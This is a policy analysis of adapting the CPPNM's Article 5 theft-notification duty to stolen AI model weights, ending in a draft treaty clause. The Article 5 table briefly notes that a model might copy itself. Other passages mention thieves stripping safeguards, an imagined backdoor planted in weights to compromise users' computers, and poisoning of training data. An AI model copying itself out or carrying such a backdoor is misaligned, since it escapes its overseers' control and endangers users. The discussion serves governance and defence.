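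What the model can do, and to whom, is a better guide than geography to which states are concerned. If the developer's tests showed that the model could break into a particular make of industrial control system, the states that use that system are concerned. The thief's identity may also help, but by the time A has identified the people who broke in, someone else may have the weights. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that when one criminal group broke into a network in 2025 and handed its access to another, the median delay was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

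B's government may also have ordered the theft, or spies from another country may have rented a server in B to throw suspicion on it. If B is the thief, B will learn from A's message that A has discovered the theft, and can move the copy before anyone asks for it. A government is probably a more likely suspect in a theft of model weights than in a theft of civilian plutonium, because a state that wants a bomb usually tries to make its own material, while intelligence services routinely steal foreign technology.

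Article 6(2) would let A withhold information that would jeopardise its security, and A might reasonably rely on that exception to delay telling B. A would find it much harder to justify silence towards D on the same ground, because it could warn D about the model's abilities without naming B.

### The missing IAEA

Under Article 5, a party must also inform the IAEA "where appropriate". No such agency exists for weights, and neither of two recent proposals would help A on 16 May. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for the UN to convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the United States and China would negotiate to establish by 2028. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes cross-border reporting on high-risk models and cites the IAEA's reporting system and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear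 Accident as precedents.

Many researchers doubt that the IAEA is a good model for AI. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, most analyses stress the limits of the comparison. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies verification as the main difficulty, because inspectors can physically check nuclear material but have no equivalent check for AI capabilities. An "IAEA for AI" might copy the agency's form but lack the knowledge that makes the agency's judgements reliable.

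That is a strong argument against assuming that an AI agency could run inspections, but a weaker one against an agency that passes on warnings, because it could forward A's message to 150 governments without measuring anything.

Besides forwarding messages, the IAEA can judge how dangerous a theft is, as it did for the uranium in Mosul. Nobody has an obvious mandate to do the same for stolen weights. A's own experts could test the model, since the developer still has it, but other governments might suspect them of playing down the danger. No outsider could check the experts' findings if A refused to share the weights with anyone.

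### Help from B, and how to recognise a copy

The co-operation duties in Article 5(2)(b) fit the example quite well. B can seize the server, find out who paid for it and see whether the weights have gone anywhere else, and B must help if A asks. The rule in Article 5(3)(c) that parties must promptly answer requests after sabotage would also suit a theft.

The reference to "verifying the integrity of the shipping container" does not fit stolen weights. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a container. Software can similarly detect a change to a file by recalculating a short code from its contents, but copying the weights leaves the original unchanged, so this check would not detect the copying.

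The same kind of code would let B's police recognise an exact copy. It would fail if the thief had altered a single number, and thieves usually have good reasons to alter a model, such as removing its safeguards. A could instead send a fingerprint, meaning a set of measurements that stay similar when someone modifies the model. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, describe a method that gives the same test sentences to two models and records what happens inside them. For each layer of the model, it measures:

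- how strongly the layer changes the model's internal representation of the text;
- how that change differs from the change in the neighbouring layer;
- how far the representation has moved from its starting point.

In the experiments, modified models followed nearly the same path as the originals, while unrelated models followed different ones. The method still worked after further training, compression and merging with another model. A fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 mebibytes, about a three-millionth of the developer's terabyte, so A could email it.

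A bad fingerprint could lead B to accuse the wrong company. Tang and colleagues also tested an older method, after correcting a statistical bias in it, on 14 models from seven families. It scored one small model as slightly more similar to an unrelated model (0.685) than to a version of itself trained to follow instructions (0.674). The tested models had 1.7 billion to 14 billion numbers each, far fewer than the 500 billion in the example, so A should be cautious about treating even a better method as proof.

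B would also need access to the suspect model's internals. That is easy once B has seized a server, but impossible if the thief is selling access to the model through a website in another country. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes fingerprints that work from a model's answers to specially chosen questions. Investigators could ask those questions through the website as ordinary customers.

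Articles 5(4) and 5(5) cover advice between states on protecting nuclear material. Governments could usefully share advice on protecting weights too, but developers compete and might not want their governments to discuss their defences abroad. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends research on hardware that would enforce the protection of weights, and suggests it could also support international verification. Such hardware would be a natural subject for consultations between governments.

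### Why the weights cannot come back

The duty to return recovered material does not fit stolen weights. If B sends the server to A, the developer receives a file it already has, and the thief may have other copies. Neither B nor the thief can prove that no other copies exist, even if the thief confesses and wants to co-operate. *AI Security Priorities* warns that someone who obtained the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model "at scale".

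Returning the server might even make matters worse. While B's police hold it as evidence, B's government has an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computers. It could make its own copy in 2.2 hours and then return the server. A would probably prefer B to destroy the stolen copy while A's experts watch, although A would still have to trust that B had not copied it earlier.

### Radiation and kilograms

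After sabotage, Article 5(3)(b) requires a party to inform states that are likely to be "radiologically affected". This test does not fit stolen weights, which emit no radiation, and shortening the phrase to "affected" would not help a party identify which states to inform. A government can estimate where wind will carry a radioactive cloud, and neighbours can detect it with their own instruments, but there is no comparable way to predict or detect where someone will use a stolen model.

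The test would work better for tampering than for theft, as long as someone discovered the tampering. Suppose the intruder had secretly altered the weights so that the model, once released, gave criminals access to its users' computers. The developer would have a list of its customers, which A could use to identify the affected countries.

The categories in Annex II also don't fit stolen weights, because they depend on mass. File size is a poor substitute, since a small model trained on dangerous biology could do more harm than a much larger one that writes advertisements, and a thief can shrink a file to a quarter of its size while keeping most of the model's abilities. The computing power used in training, which California's SB 53 uses as a threshold, is a somewhat better measure, and tests of what the model can do are better still.

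This failure matters less than it seems to, because Article 5 does not use the categories. But the CPPNM defines nuclear material precisely, and the imaginary treaty would need a rule excluding weights that anyone can download. Otherwise, stealing a laptop with a free model on it would count as a theft of model weights.

### When an army uses the same model

The CPPNM does not apply to material "used or retained for military purposes". This boundary is normally clear for nuclear material, because a piece of plutonium is either in a power company's store or in a warhead. It would be less clear for model weights, because the same weights can help a bank check its software and help an army plan cyberattacks on the same day, on different computers or even the same ones.

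Suppose A's defence ministry has its own copy of the developer's model. A could argue that the weights are "used for military purposes" and so it owes nobody a warning. Other states could reply that the thief took the developer's copy, which was not in military use. That reply seems right if each copy counts as a separate item, as each can of plutonium does. But if "model weights" means the numbers themselves, wherever they are stored, a single military user could exempt the whole model from the treaty.

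The choice between these readings could decide whether the duty has any practical value. Armed forces are most likely to want the most capable models, and other states have most reason to fear the theft of those same models. The word "retained" adds to the problem, because A could say it was keeping the model for future military use.

Article 2(4)(b) adds a smaller complication, because the treaty might not govern a peacetime theft by B's military hackers. A's duty to warn D should probably still apply, for the same reason it would after an army shells a power station.

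### Is a warning pointless once copies exist?

One objection is that a warning helps police find stolen plutonium but comes too late to get stolen weights back. In the example, this is largely true of recovery, because by 16 May the thief has had the model for two weeks, long enough to make 151 copies one after another over a single gigabit connection.

A warning has uses besides recovery, though. The developer still has the original model, so it can use it to search widely used software for many of the flaws that the thief will find, and report them to the companies that can fix them. A can include the most urgent ones in its notice to B and D. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents can already find previously unknown flaws, which allows defenders to fix them early. A government that has lost plutonium can't use its remaining stock to protect its neighbours in this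 way.

D has other options that don't depend on A's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures against cyberattacks that D's hospitals could put in place or check within days:

- requiring a second proof of identity at login;
- dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest;
- keeping backups offline and practising how to restore them.

If the stolen model were dangerous because of its capabilities in biology, D could ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more strictly. Hosting companies could look for the model's fingerprint on the machines they rent out. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also suggests freezing financial flows in an emergency. That might stop a criminal who needs to rent chips, but probably not a government that owns them.

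Hospitals should take many of these precautions anyway. This only slightly weakens the case for a warning, because organisations put off security work and a specific danger is a good reason to do it now. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on how effective the precautions are in an AI context.

The objection holds in several situations. If a capable government stole the weights to speed up its own AI research, D could do almost nothing with a warning, because the thief would not be attacking D's computers. If the thief has already published the weights, governments can learn of it from the news. And a warning that arrives a year late may concern a model that no longer matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using data from 2025, put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about a year behind the best closed ones. An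 unreleased model may be further ahead, but its special danger probably lasts for months or a few years, while stolen plutonium remains usable in a bomb for decades.

The speed of a warning therefore matters more for weights than for plutonium. Within the first hours, B might stop the copying or catch the thief's next transfer. For some weeks or months after that, other states can repair software and prepare for attacks.

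### Article 5, clause by clause

| Clause | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1), points of contact | Good | The UN already keeps and tests a similar list for cyber incidents |
| 5(2), help with recovery and protection | Partial | States can protect their networks, but cannot recover every copy |
| 5(2)(a), "unlawful taking" | Strained | The developer keeps the original and may not notice for weeks; a model might copy itself |
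| 5(2)(a), credible threat | Good | It covers an intruder near the weights before anyone can prove copying |
| 5(2)(a), "as soon as possible" | Good | A can warn B before it knows who the thief is |
| 5(2)(a), states that appear "concerned" | Strained | A thief can use a copy almost anywhere, and B may be the thief |
| 5(2)(a), informing the IAEA | Fails for now | No comparable agency exists for AI |
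| 5(2)(b), exchange of information | Good | A can send the server's address and a fingerprint of the model |
| 5(2)(b), checking the shipping container | Fails | Copying leaves the original file unchanged |
| 5(2)(b)(i) and (ii), co-ordination and assistance | Good | B can seize the server and trace who rented it |
| 5(2)(b)(iii), return | Fails | B can return one copy and keep another, and so can the thief |
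| 5(3)(a), warning by a third state | Good, if extended to theft | C knows that A is the state to warn |
| 5(3)(b), "radiologically affected" | Fails | Weights give off no radiation, and nobody can predict where a thief will use them |
| 5(3)(c), answering requests for help | Good | A quick yes or no is useful in any emergency |
| 5(4) and 5(5), advice on protection | Partial | Governments can share advice, but developers guard commercial secrets |
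| 2(5), military exclusion | Strained | The same weights can serve a bank and an army |
| Annex II, categories by mass | Fails | Neither mass nor file size shows how dangerous a model is |

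## Would governments use such a duty for weights, and what wording would help?

Under a duty to warn about stolen weights, governments would probably warn mostly their allies. They would be slower to warn rivals about weights than about plutonium, because the warning would benefit the sender less and might help the recipient. Better wording can't remove that problem, but it could speed up warnings and make it harder for a government to hide that it failed to give one.

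### What a government gains and loses by sending a notice

| Consideration | Stolen plutonium | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | Falls largely on the government, which licenses or owns the site | Falls first on a private company |
| Exposure of weak security | The operator can add guards or move what is left | Other developers may have the same weakness for years |
| Help with recovery | Large, since foreign police may find all of it | Small once the thief has made copies |
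| Alarm among allies | Fear of a bomb | Fear of cyberattacks, and doubts about sharing technology with the sender |
| Advantage to a rival | Little, if the rival has its own plutonium | The rival may learn what the model can do and where a copy is |

Whether a government would notify others depends most on whether they could help recover what was stolen. A government that has lost plutonium wants its neighbours to search for it, so it has a good reason to call them even without a treaty. After a theft of weights, a notice mainly benefits other countries, while the government sending it has to admit a failure and gets little in return.

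A state does have one selfish reason to report a theft. Suppose criminals steal a model from a developer in state A and use it to attack power stations in state D. If D's investigators recognise the model, they may suspect A's government. An earlier warning from A would be good evidence that A was a victim too. The warning matters most between rivals, since an ally would probably ask A for an explanation before blaming it.

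Embarrassment may be less likely to keep a government silent about stolen weights than about stolen nuclear material, because the government can blame the company. But that gives the company more reason to hide the theft from the government.

The fear of exposing weak security is reasonable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites research suggesting that securing weights against the most capable state attackers could take many years. A rival that learns of one successful theft might try the same method on other companies. That risk justifies keeping the method secret, but it doesn't justify concealing that the theft happened.

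The advantage that a report could give rivals is harder to deal with. If China told the United States that it had lost three kilograms of plutonium, the United States would learn nothing useful for its own weapons programme. If China said that a copy of its best unreleased model was on a server in Virginia, American officials could seize the server and study the model. A state may therefore be least willing to tell the country best placed to help.

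### Does competition make silence likelier?

The best argument that governments would not warn rivals about stolen weights is that they think too much is at stake. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. An official who believes that will think a warning is not worth giving if it gives China even a small advantage. Nuclear rivals have a clearer common interest, because neither wants terrorists to have a bomb and neither gains much from the other's missing plutonium.

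Accusations of theft also make talks harder. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (July 2026) described how American threats to sanction Chinese developers over alleged theft and export-control violations put a planned dialogue at risk. A government is unlikely to report a theft in confidence to the state it thinks is responsible.

The best counterargument is that rivals need a warning channel more than friends do, because they are quicker to suspect each other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says an alert system does not require the US and China to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A criminal group with a stolen model could attack hospitals in both countries, and each government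 might at first blame the other.

Competition can also encourage a government to disclose its losses. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies published an advisory about distillation that anyone may share (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. Although distillation is not weight theft, the agencies still had to admit that American companies had failed to stop it. They had good reason to publish the advisory because it put pressure on China and helped other companies defend themselves, neither of which a confidential notice to China would have done.

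Competition probably makes governments less likely to tell rivals about stolen weights than about stolen nuclear material. They are most likely to stay silent when the stolen model is far ahead of the rival's own models or when the rival may be the thief. A warning would be much more plausible if criminals stole a model that was useful mainly for attacking banks. Competition gives a government less reason to hide a theft from its allies, and it may even want their support against the thief.

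### The new channel between the United States and China

Less than three weeks after the advisory, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence (SI)". On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

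The announcements create a way to send a warning but do not specify when either country must use it, so they are closer to the point of contact in Article 5(1) than to the duty to inform in Article 5(2). Bessent had earlier said that the American proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security, which would probably include the theft of a frontier model's weights. It is unclear whether the final agreement has the same scope.

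The practical details are also missing. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. Such accounts leave out a great deal, so the omission is only weak evidence of slow progress.

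A better reason for caution is that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as Lim and Kok recall. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the two countries could easily set up a new mechanism, but that the question was whether they would use it effectively.

### What research suggests rivals could agree on

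Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at four ways in which working with a rival on AI safety could backfire:

- it could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere;
- it could help the rival catch up or move ahead;
- it could reveal other sensitive information;
- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

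The paper applies these risks to four kinds of work and concludes that two are the most suitable for cooperation between rivals: methods of verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, meaning written procedures and standards. It rates shared computing infrastructure and joint testing of models as riskier. These conclusions are judgements rather than experimental results, and the paper does not try to measure the benefits of cooperation.

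The protocols they discuss include standards for reporting incidents. Rivals could start with a common definition of an AI incident, but would then have to agree on what information to share, with whom, and how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it. Article 5 answers only some of these questions, and mostly in vague terms.

Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols fairly safe because states can write them from knowledge they already share. That is a good reason to think rivals could agree on a clause about stolen weights. It gives little reason to expect them to comply, because sending a notice that describes a real model's dangerous abilities may reveal a great deal, even though writing the requirement reveals nothing. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that states tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests, so each side might push for a definition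 of "incident" that mostly covers the other's failures.

They see room for cooperation on securing weights as well. Each developer's defences would have to stay confidential, but countries could develop common technical standards and ways for outsiders to check security without seeing the weights. In an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

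Weights are a harder case than Soviet warheads, which the United States did not want to steal. A government that wants to copy a rival's models has a reason to want them poorly guarded. It would still want the rival to keep criminals out, but most security improvements work against both spies and criminals.

### The cryptography briefing of December 2026

The United States and Britain recently showed how allies can share news of a digital danger. On 2 December 2026, the American National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography now used to keep messages and payments private. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

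Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the affected algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The news apparently went from AI companies to the American government and then to an ally, the route a notice about stolen weights would need to take.

Britain could use the warning without publishing the sensitive part. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office backed the NSA's view that the risk was serious but neither imminent nor pervasive. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, and told organisations that the existing deadlines for moving to newer cryptography were not optional. Those deadlines run to the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

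The episode suggests that close allies can share this kind of secret without a rule like Article 5. But Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence on foreign communications under a standing agreement since 1946, so this is close to the easiest possible case. Many other countries have no such arrangement with the United States. Whitehouse did not say when the briefing took place, so it is unclear how quickly the information was shared.

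The briefing does not show how a government would treat a rival. It is unknown whether the United States told China anything in private. The United States had a reason not to, because a government that knows of a weakness in cryptography can use it to read a rival's messages. China could read the NSA's public warning, but the warning did not identify the algorithms.

It is also weak evidence that governments would disclose a theft, even to allies, because the United States had lost nothing and had no failure to admit. A briefing that admitted the loss of its best company's best model would have been much harder to give.

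### A clause for stolen weights

The following clause keeps the useful parts of Article 5 and fills its main gaps. It is written for a treaty with a small secretariat, which could be the UN office that already runs the directory of cyber contacts.

1. A party that has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has copied unreleased model weights without permission, or is about to, shall inform any state where it believes a copy is and any state that the model's abilities put in serious danger. No state has to ask first. The party may delay informing a state that it reasonably suspects of ordering the theft.
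2. The party shall send the first notice as soon as possible, and at the latest 24 hours after it has those grounds. It shall require developers in its territory to report to it within 24 hours of having them.
3. The first notice shall give the likely time of the copying, the serious harm the model could help someone do, the location of any known copy, the action the recipient could take, and a contact who answers at any hour. It shall state which of these facts the party does not yet know. The party may withhold how the thief got in and how it learned of the theft. National law does not excuse a party from giving the minimum in this paragraph.
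4. Each January, every party shall tell the secretariat how many notices it sent and received in the previous year. The secretariat shall keep each party's figures confidential and publish the total.
5. Twice a year, the secretariat shall send a test notice to every party's contact without warning, and publish the number that replied within two hours.

### No need for a request

Paragraph 1 settles the argument over whether Article 5 requires a state to inform others that have not asked. The drawbacks are that governments lose a convenient excuse for staying silent and will sometimes warn a state that would rather not have known.

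A government often can't know every state that a stolen model endangers, but the developer's own tests should help identify some of them, and the clause requires notice only to states in serious danger. The exception for a suspected thief is more open to abuse, since a government could claim to suspect any rival it did not want to help. But few governments would sign without the exception, because they would have to tell a thief that they had discovered the theft. The word "delay" at least means that the government must send the notice once it no longer has good reason for its suspicion.

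The grounds for a notice can come from any source. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses ten incidents to test rules for raising an incident to the international level. In one, a network of more than 280 websites fed Russian propaganda into the data used to train AI models. Investigators identified the operation through intelligence work, journalism and outside audits rather than by monitoring the AI systems. A treaty that counted only what developers detect would miss thefts discovered in these ways. The paper also changes one fact at a time, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changes. Negotiators could test the term "serious danger" in the same way before adopting it.

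Governments would probably also demand an exclusion for military models. It should cover only the armed forces' own copies.

### A deadline of 24 hours

"As soon as possible" lets a slow government delay too long, so paragraph 2 keeps the phrase and adds a time limit. In the earlier example, an engineer found the suspicious transfer at 10 a.m. on 16 May. The developer would have to report it by 10 a.m. on 17 May, and the government would have to warn other states by 10 a.m. on 18 May. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could make 21 more copies in those 48 hours, so governments should not routinely wait until the limit to send a warning.

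Such a duty would require a duty officer at night and at weekends, and would lead to more warnings that turn out to be wrong. Officials are likely to object that they would have to speak before they knew the facts, though they may state what they do not know and correct the notice later.

A more serious objection is that many countries are not ready. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that national systems for detecting, classifying and responding to AI incidents must come before international coordination. A warning does have to start with national detection, but governments need not make the rules in that order. The deadline for developers would give each party a reason to build its national system. A country that fails to notice a theft would not breach the clause, because its 24 hours would never begin. The countries with the worst detection would therefore have the lightest duty, a problem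 the clause cannot fix.

### Minimum contents

Article 5 would allow a one-sentence notice, and Iraq did not state in its letter about Mosul whether the uranium was enriched. Paragraph 3 calls for the facts a recipient needs to act. The drawback is that the sender must describe what the model can do, and a rival could learn that a certain ability is possible and start working towards it.

A government will probably object that describing what a stolen model can do gives intelligence to a competitor. A general description should usually be enough. The NSA did not name an algorithm in its public warning about cryptography, but the warning still gave network operators a reason to move to newer standards sooner. A government could likewise warn that a model finds unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, without listing the flaws or explaining how the developer trained it. The rival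 would still gain some advantage, which the government would have to accept in exchange for receiving similar warnings.

The sentence on national law would be the hardest to negotiate, because Article 6(2) of the CPPNM lets secrecy laws limit what a state shares. If that sentence kept the United States or China from joining, it would be better to shorten the list of what a notice must contain than to let secrecy laws override the list. A short list would still give other states something to act on, but if secrecy laws came first, a party with a broad one could exempt itself from the whole duty.

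### A yearly count

Nobody outside government can tell how often states have used Article 5. Paragraph 4 would give the public one number a year, for a few hours' work by each party. It would also help the secretariat find lost messages. If the parties reported sending nine notices to one another but receiving only seven, the secretariat could ask what happened to the other two.

The most likely objection is that a year's only notice would be easy to identify, which is also a problem for an annual count of Article 5 notices. The secretariat could publish "fewer than five" in years with few notices. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that anonymisation, aggregation and access controls could let organisations share incident details without exposing proprietary information, and a published total is about the simplest form of aggregation. It also suggests tying reporting requirements to the benefits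 of taking part. The secretariat could reserve training and technical help for parties that report their figures, but it should never withhold a warning.

A count of zero could mean that nobody stole any weights or that nobody reported a theft. It would still be more informative than no figure, especially in a year when the press had reported several thefts.

### Regular exercises

Nobody is known to have tested the CPPNM's list of contacts, and a contact number is useless in an emergency if nobody answers it. The exercises in paragraph 5 would be a small burden for a large government. A small one might object that it cannot keep an official on duty overnight for a call that may never come. It could name an office that is already staffed overnight, such as its police headquarters, as long as the staff know whom to wake.

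A rival might answer every test call within minutes and still ignore a real one, because exercises test telephones and staff, not willingness to respond. But a government with a record of prompt replies would find it hard to claim afterwards that the message never arrived.

Developers should join at least one exercise a year, because the first person to notice a weight theft will probably work for a company. The two-hour test of foreign contacts will not help if that person does not know which government office to call. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the American proposal.
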